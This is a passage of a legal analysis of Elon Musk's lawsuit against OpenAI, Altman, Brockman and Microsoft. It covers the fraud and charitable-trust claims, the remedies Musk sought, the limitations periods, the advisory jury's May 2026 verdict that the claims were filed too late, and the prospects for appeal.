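OpenAI also argued that Musk never expected payment and could not have, because a donor who expects a substantial benefit in return is generally not making a charitable gift. It cited *Coleman v. Frontier Mission Fellowship* (2023), an unpublished California decision about a man who donated his services to a university on condition that it keep its campus permanently. The court rejected his quasi-contract claim as an attempt to enforce a conditional donation. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a plaintiff must have expected payment when suing for the value of services, but Musk was suing over money. Her order does not discuss *Coleman*,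 which differs on its facts because it involved services. However, the court in that case also found no authority for using quasi-contract to recover conditional donations to a nonprofit.

### The 2017 emails and Brockman's notes

To prove fraud, a plaintiff must show that the defendant made a knowingly false statement and that the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. A promise can count as a false statement because making one implies an intention to keep it. Making a promise without that intention is promissory fraud. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of promising to keep OpenAI a nonprofit while they planned a for-profit company.

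The argument began in August 2017, when Shivon Zilis sent Musk the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman were proposing. Musk told her to encourage them to start a company, and added that he had had enough. On 20 September he wrote to the founders: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would give no more money until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Zilis that he would also like to continue with the nonprofit.

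Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers called a diary, gave a different picture. In September he wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he and Sutskever showed Musk ways of raising more charitable money. Afterwards he wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. The January 2026 order quotes these further entries:

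- "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit"
- "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie"
- "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him"

Brockman also predicted that Musk would "correctly" say that they had not been honest with him. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Gonzalez Rogers found that a jury could read Brockman's notes as evidence of an intent to deceive. It could also read them as the thoughts of someone trying not to make a promise he might break. Fraud depends on what a speaker intends when he speaks, and the most damaging entries came more than six weeks after the September assurances. Brockman reassured Musk again in January 2018, after writing them, but said only that OpenAI would "try" its best to remain a nonprofit. The notes are also weaker evidence against Altman, who did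 not write them.

### OpenAI's answers to the fraud claim

OpenAI argued that the September replies, which expressed enthusiasm, were too vague to be promises. In *Clay v. Koch* (1996), a federal court in California had found a statement that someone was "committed" to a company too vague to support a fraud claim. In 2025, ruling on the complaint alone, Gonzalez Rogers had called it a toss-up whether Musk had identified legally binding promises. But by January 2026 she was satisfied that the statements concerned a potential fact, the existence and maintenance of OpenAI's nonprofit structure.

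OpenAI also argued that the statements could not have led Musk to give most of the money, because he gave it before anyone made them. He gave about a quarter of his total after leaving the board. The judge held that the timing affected the amount of his loss and the deadline for suing, but not whether the statements could be fraudulent.

Musk testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled". OpenAI argued that if he suspected this, he was not relying on what he was told. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury should decide, because Altman and Brockman had reassured him afterwards and he had kept paying. Musk testified that he agreed to continue once he understood that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, open-source organisation.

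OpenAI also pointed to Musk's suggestion, which it dated to February 2018, that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow". In a public statement about the injunction ruling, OpenAI (2025) described this as a plan to merge a for-profit OpenAI into Tesla, and said that Musk left because he could not take control. The suggestion makes it harder to believe that nonprofit status was a fixed term of his gifts. But it does not defeat the fraud claim, because a donor can propose changing an arrangement and still object if others change it without telling him. The judge also recorded that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

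### The claims that depended on the trust

Constructive fraud requires a relationship of trust but, unlike ordinary fraud, does not require a knowing lie. Donors and charities do not automatically have such a relationship, and Musk said that his arose from the charitable trust. If his gifts were general support, OpenAI owed him no special duty, and this claim failed along with the trust claim. Gonzalez Rogers let it go forward only because she let the trust claim go forward.

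Musk's claim that Microsoft aided a breach of duty had the same weakness, and it also required proof that Microsoft knew of the breach. Suspicion is not enough, though a jury may infer knowledge from circumstances. In March 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, responded to Altman's commercial plans by asking whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware" of them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". According to notes of an October 2020 meeting, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". Microsoft also knew in 2022 that one aim of a planned restructuring was to remove the nonprofit from formal control.

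Microsoft defended itself by citing its investment agreements, in which OpenAI had stated that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. No witness had testified to telling Microsoft about a duty to Musk. The judge sent the claim to trial, but Scott's email shows only that he suspected donors would object, not that he knew of a legal duty to them. Her dismissal of the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft was easier to justify, since Musk had given Microsoft nothing directly.

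### What Musk asked for

On 16 January 2026, the day after the summary judgment order, Musk filed a notice of the remedies he wanted. The main one was disgorgement, an order to give up wrongful gains, which a court measures by what the defendant gained and not by what the claimant lost. His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, took the value of OpenAI's for-profit company, multiplied it by the nonprofit's share, and multiplied the result by the portion he credited to Musk's contributions. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) reported the ranges, which add up as follows:

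| Gains sought from | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.50 billion | $109.43 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.30 billion | $25.06 billion |
| Total | $78.80 billion | $134.49 billion |

The often-quoted $134 billion is therefore the top of the combined range. After the verdict, Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gave a figure of $150 billion. The $134 billion figure is better, because $150 billion exceeds the highest January total and Musk's later notice did not state an amount for the gains he wanted returned.

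The OpenAI portion alone was roughly 1,700 to 2,900 times what Musk had given. *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft in 'wrongful gains'* (Business Recorder, 2026) reports that he justified this by comparing himself to an early investor in a startup. But investors earn such returns because they own shares, and Musk was suing on the basis that his money was a charitable gift. Wazzan testified that all of the OpenAI gains he had calculated belonged to the nonprofit, so Musk was asking the charity he said he was protecting to pay him.

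Musk changed the remedies he sought on 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026), he said that he would seek nothing for himself. He wanted OpenAI's and Microsoft's wrongful gains, including Altman's and Brockman's equity, to go to the OpenAI charity. He also wanted the court to remove both men from their posts, hold OpenAI to its founding commitments and reverse its conversion.

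This suited a trust claim much better, because the usual aim of enforcing a trust is to restore property to its purpose. But OpenAI (2026) called the change a "legal ambush" and objected that Musk was now suing on the nonprofit's behalf, which Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2025 he had no standing to do. It also noted that California's statute on removing a charity's directors allows only a director, enough of its members or the attorney general to request their removal. Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, it added, had testified that he was concerned about earlier restructurings, not the 2025 one that Musk now wanted to reverse.

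Wazzan's calculation no longer fitted either, because the only gains he had measured among the OpenAI defendants were the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit cannot hand its gains over to itself. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) still reported that Musk wanted up to $134 billion for the charity. Gonzalez Rogers planned to decide the remedies herself after the verdict, but Musk lost, so she did not have to.

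The change did affect which claims went to trial. In January Musk had also asked for punitive damages, which punish a defendant for deliberate wrongdoing. *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, explained that the judge ruled he could not have them once he stopped seeking compensation for his own loss. To prove fraud, he would still have had to persuade jurors that he had believed people he testified he had suspected, and the fraud claims now offered him little that the trust claim did not. Musk asked to drop both fraud claims, saying he wanted to "streamline" the case, and the judge granted his request on 24 April, three days before jury selection.

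## Filing in time, and how the case ended

Musk filed his federal complaint on 5 August 2024, about seven years after he first became suspicious of his co-founders and almost four years after his last payment. A claimant must file within a set time, called the limitations period, or the claim fails, however strong it is. OpenAI could therefore win without showing that it had kept any promise.

### How the deadlines work

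In California, the period for filing a claim normally starts when the last element of the claim occurs, which in a trust claim is usually the breach. The discovery rule can delay the start until the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to discover it. He has reason to once he is on inquiry notice, which means he knows enough that a reasonable person would investigate, even if he chooses not to.

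Piedmont Exedra reported that Gonzalez Rogers told the jury to allow three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued on 5 August 2024, so the cutoffs were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known before its cutoff that he had it. The claim against Microsoft also had a three-year period, but Musk did not sue Microsoft until 14 November 2024, so the cutoff for that claim was 14 November 2021. Piedmont Exedra gives that date correctly once and then misprints the year as 2022.

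The unjust enrichment claim had the shorter filing period because Musk, according to the January 2026 order on FindLaw, conceded at the hearing that it was a quasi-contract claim. California allows two years to sue on obligations that do not arise from a written document, and three years for fraud.

The table shows when each claim would have expired if the clock had started with a given event.

| Event that might have started the clock | Trust claim expires | Unjust enrichment expires |
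|---|---|---|
| Musk's suspicions, 2017 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Altman sends Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP, 31 August 2018 | August 2021 | August 2020 |
| OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, 11 March 2019 | March 2022 | March 2021 |
| Musk posts that Microsoft has "captured" OpenAI, September 2020 | September 2023 | September 2022 |
| Microsoft's second investment, March 2021 | March 2024 | March 2023 |
| Microsoft's third investment, January 2023 | January 2026 | January 2025 |

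A lawsuit filed in August 2024 is on time only under the last row. Musk's earlier state court suit, filed in February 2024 and withdrawn that June, would also have met the March 2024 deadline. But he said the 2021 deal had not troubled him, so the later filing probably made little difference to his case.

### What Musk knew and when

Musk's own testimony gave OpenAI some of its best evidence. He said under oath before the trial that in 2017 he "felt he was being tricked". He began to suspect that Altman and Brockman really wanted a "closed-source maximum-profit entity", which is close to what he later accused them of in court. But OpenAI had no for-profit arm in 2017, so he had no breach of trust to sue over. The testimony hurt his case more by showing that he was already suspicious when the later news arrived.

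Altman sent Musk that news directly, first in the term sheet in August 2018 and then in a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019. Musk answered neither. People close to him had also received information about the plans. After press coverage on 11 March, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial stake in the new business. In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, Musk wrote publicly that this "does seem like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

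Musk's account of these years has three stages. In 2017 he was suspicious but kept giving money after Altman and Brockman reassured him. He then saw OpenAI take on investors, but did not conclude that its 2019 and 2021 deals with Microsoft gave him a claim. In 2022, according to FindLaw's article on the verdict, he decided that OpenAI had become a profit-making company worth $20 billion. He said the defendants "stole the charity" with the $10 billion deal of January 2023.

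The date of the last stage is awkward for Musk. Before the trial, he had said he discovered the alleged wrongdoing in 2023, which would put every claim in time. A discovery in 2022 would still be in time for the trust claim, but for the unjust enrichment claim only if it came after 5 August that year.

Musk's best support is what OpenAI did not tell him. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors were "clear that they should never expect a profit". The January order found no evidence that Altman told him the details of the profit cap or how much the nonprofit had transferred to the for-profit side. Musk called the public disclosures "bare bones" and the cap "illusory".

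These omissions help Musk on one of the two terms he said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. They help him much less on the other, that it stay open source, because he had publicly complained about the GPT-3 licence almost a year before the earliest cutoff. Inquiry notice also does not require a claimant to know the full extent of a wrong. Musk, a co-founder, had suspected a swindle and then received the term sheet for a profit-making subsidiary, so he could have asked how high the cap was.

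### Why timing went to trial

OpenAI had tried to end the case on these facts in January 2026. Gonzalez Rogers refused because at summary judgment she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. Ninth Circuit precedent places "an extremely difficult burden" on a defendant who asks a court to decide without a trial when a claimant had notice of a fraud. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that no outsider could have seen how far it had gone until 2023. She found that a jury could accept either his account or OpenAI's.

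Her ruling covered only the fraud and unjust enrichment claims. OpenAI had attacked the trust claim on other grounds, Musk's standing and the lack of a specific purpose, so the trial was the first real test of whether that claim was filed too late. The May verdict is consistent with the January order, because a judge must leave a dispute for trial if a jury could decide it either way.

### Could the 2023 deal start a new clock?

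In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". If the deal was a separate breach, Musk could not have known about it before it happened, and his earlier suspicions would not matter.

California law sometimes allows this. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), which Gonzalez Rogers cited in January for the basic rules on timing, a customer had noticed years before he sued that he was being overcharged for leased copiers. The state's Supreme Court let him sue over the more recent charges because each one could start its own limitations period. A claimant who relies on this rule can recover only for the recent wrongs, which for Musk would have meant the 2023 deal and anything later, not the original move of staff and technology out of the nonprofit.

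The comparison suits the trust claim better than the unjust enrichment claim. A trustee has a continuing duty and may break it more than once. But the benefit Musk said OpenAI had unjustly kept was his own money, and he made his last payment in September 2020. OpenAI argued in January that this made the unjust enrichment claim late.

Musk also had to explain why the earlier deals were acceptable. The 2019 agreement had already given Microsoft a right to profits and kept one model closed for a year. If that agreement was inconsistent with the terms of his gifts, he had a claim in 2019, and if it was consistent with them, it is hard to see why a larger deal of the same kind was not. He argued that the 2023 deal was so much bigger that it changed what OpenAI was. That is a reasonable argument about degree, but it is difficult to tie such a change to a date.

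OpenAI and Altman said that nobody had ever promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk knew this, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly returned to the "captured" post. Piedmont Exedra called this a delicate argument for defendants who also denied that there had been any wrong to discover, but a defendant can consistently argue that its conduct was lawful and that, even if it wasn't, the claimant had known about it for years.

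According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of the instructions, the jurors had to decide whether Musk knew or should have known before the cutoff "that he had a claim that he could bring". The summary mentions no separate rule for a later breach. On that wording, jurors who thought he could have sued over the 2019 restructuring might well never have asked whether the 2023 deal was a new wrong.

### The trial and the verdict

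According to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*, Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase shortly before it began, though she had earlier indicated that she would not. The nine jurors had an advisory role, and only in the liability phase. She could reject their verdict but had said that she would probably follow it.

The jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses and received 17 pages of instructions. Their verdict form had eight questions and began with the limitations period, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026). On 18 May they deliberated for less than two hours and reached a unanimous verdict.

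Chakraborty describes the verdict form in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. Question 1 asked whether the limitations period barred the trust claim. The jurors ticked "yes", so they skipped the liability questions for that claim and went to Question 3, which asked the same about the unjust enrichment claim. They ticked "yes" again and, as the form instructed, skipped the remaining questions. They therefore answered two questions, although *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, a Daily Journal report, says they stopped at the first.

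In giving those two answers, the jurors did not have to say which event should have alerted Musk, or whether he actually knew of his claims or only should have known. FindLaw's article on the verdict states that the jury concluded he was aware of OpenAI's change before 2021. The jurors were not asked that, and the cutoff for the trust claim was in August 2021.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as the court's own and immediately dismissed the claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026). She had begun hearing evidence on remedies while the jury deliberated, and Local News Matters reported that those hearings would not continue.

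The jury never decided whether Musk had created a trust or whether anyone had broken it. It also did not decide whether he had sued Microsoft in time, because that claim could not survive without the trust claim. And it skipped two further defences:

- Laches bars a claimant whose unreasonable delay has harmed the defendant. It has no fixed number of years, so it can defeat even a claim filed within the limitations period.
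- Unclean hands bars a claimant whose own serious misconduct is directly related to the claim.

If an appeal court revived Musk's claims, the defendants could raise both again.

### Musk's "calendar technicality"

After the verdict Musk wrote on X that the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He said he would appeal because "creating a precedent to loot charities is incredibly destructive", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

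Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but the reasons for time limits apply unusually strongly to his case. Memories fade and people come to remember agreements in ways that suit them, which matters most when little is in writing. In 2026 Musk was asking a jury to determine, largely from his own testimony, the terms of gifts he had begun making in 2016. A deadline also stops a claimant from waiting to see whether a venture becomes valuable before objecting to it. Microsoft committed $10 billion more in 2023, and employees built careers on a structure that Musk had known about since at least 2019.

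Musk's side can argue that the public should not lose a charity's assets because a donor sued late. California addresses that concern by giving the attorney general more time. Section 12596 of its Government Code allows ten years after a claim accrues for a suit to enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI transferred assets out of the nonprofit after creating OpenAI LP in March 2019, so that period would not end before 2029. The verdict against Musk did not take away Attorney General Rob Bonta's power to sue, though Bonta has little reason to use it after negotiating terms for the 2025 restructuring.

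The verdict depended on what Musk in particular knew, so it isn't a precedent for looting charities either. A suit by another donor, who had never seen a term sheet or sat on the board, might have been in time.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

By 26 May, Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal, according to Swift (2026) in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. The Decoder (2026) quoted Musk's announcement that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. It is unclear whether he has since filed a notice of appeal, or whether Gonzalez Rogers has issued written findings and a judgment.

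An appeal normally has to wait until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and the phase-two claims were still open. Molo said he expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal without waiting for them. Under the federal rules, she can enter a separate judgment on the finished claims if she finds no good reason for delay.

The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of the claims was a question of fact, according to Fortune. Appeal judges accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decide questions of law afresh. The jury's unanimity gives her findings only limited protection because its verdict was advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. A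 judge who uses an advisory jury must make her own findings, and saying that the evidence supports the jury's answer does not quite meet that requirement.

Musk is unlikely to succeed by arguing again about what he knew in 2019 or 2020. He would have a better chance with the legal argument that the 2023 deal could be a new breach with its own filing deadline, if his lawyers raised it properly at trial. Even if that argument succeeded, he would win only another chance to prove the trust existed, and OpenAI could challenge his standing again.

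Phase two contains nine of Musk's and xAI's claims, most of them under antitrust law, and OpenAI's two counterclaims. None of the nine requires proof of a charitable trust. In July 2026 Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They doubted the claims would succeed, given Gonzalez Rogers's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at trial.
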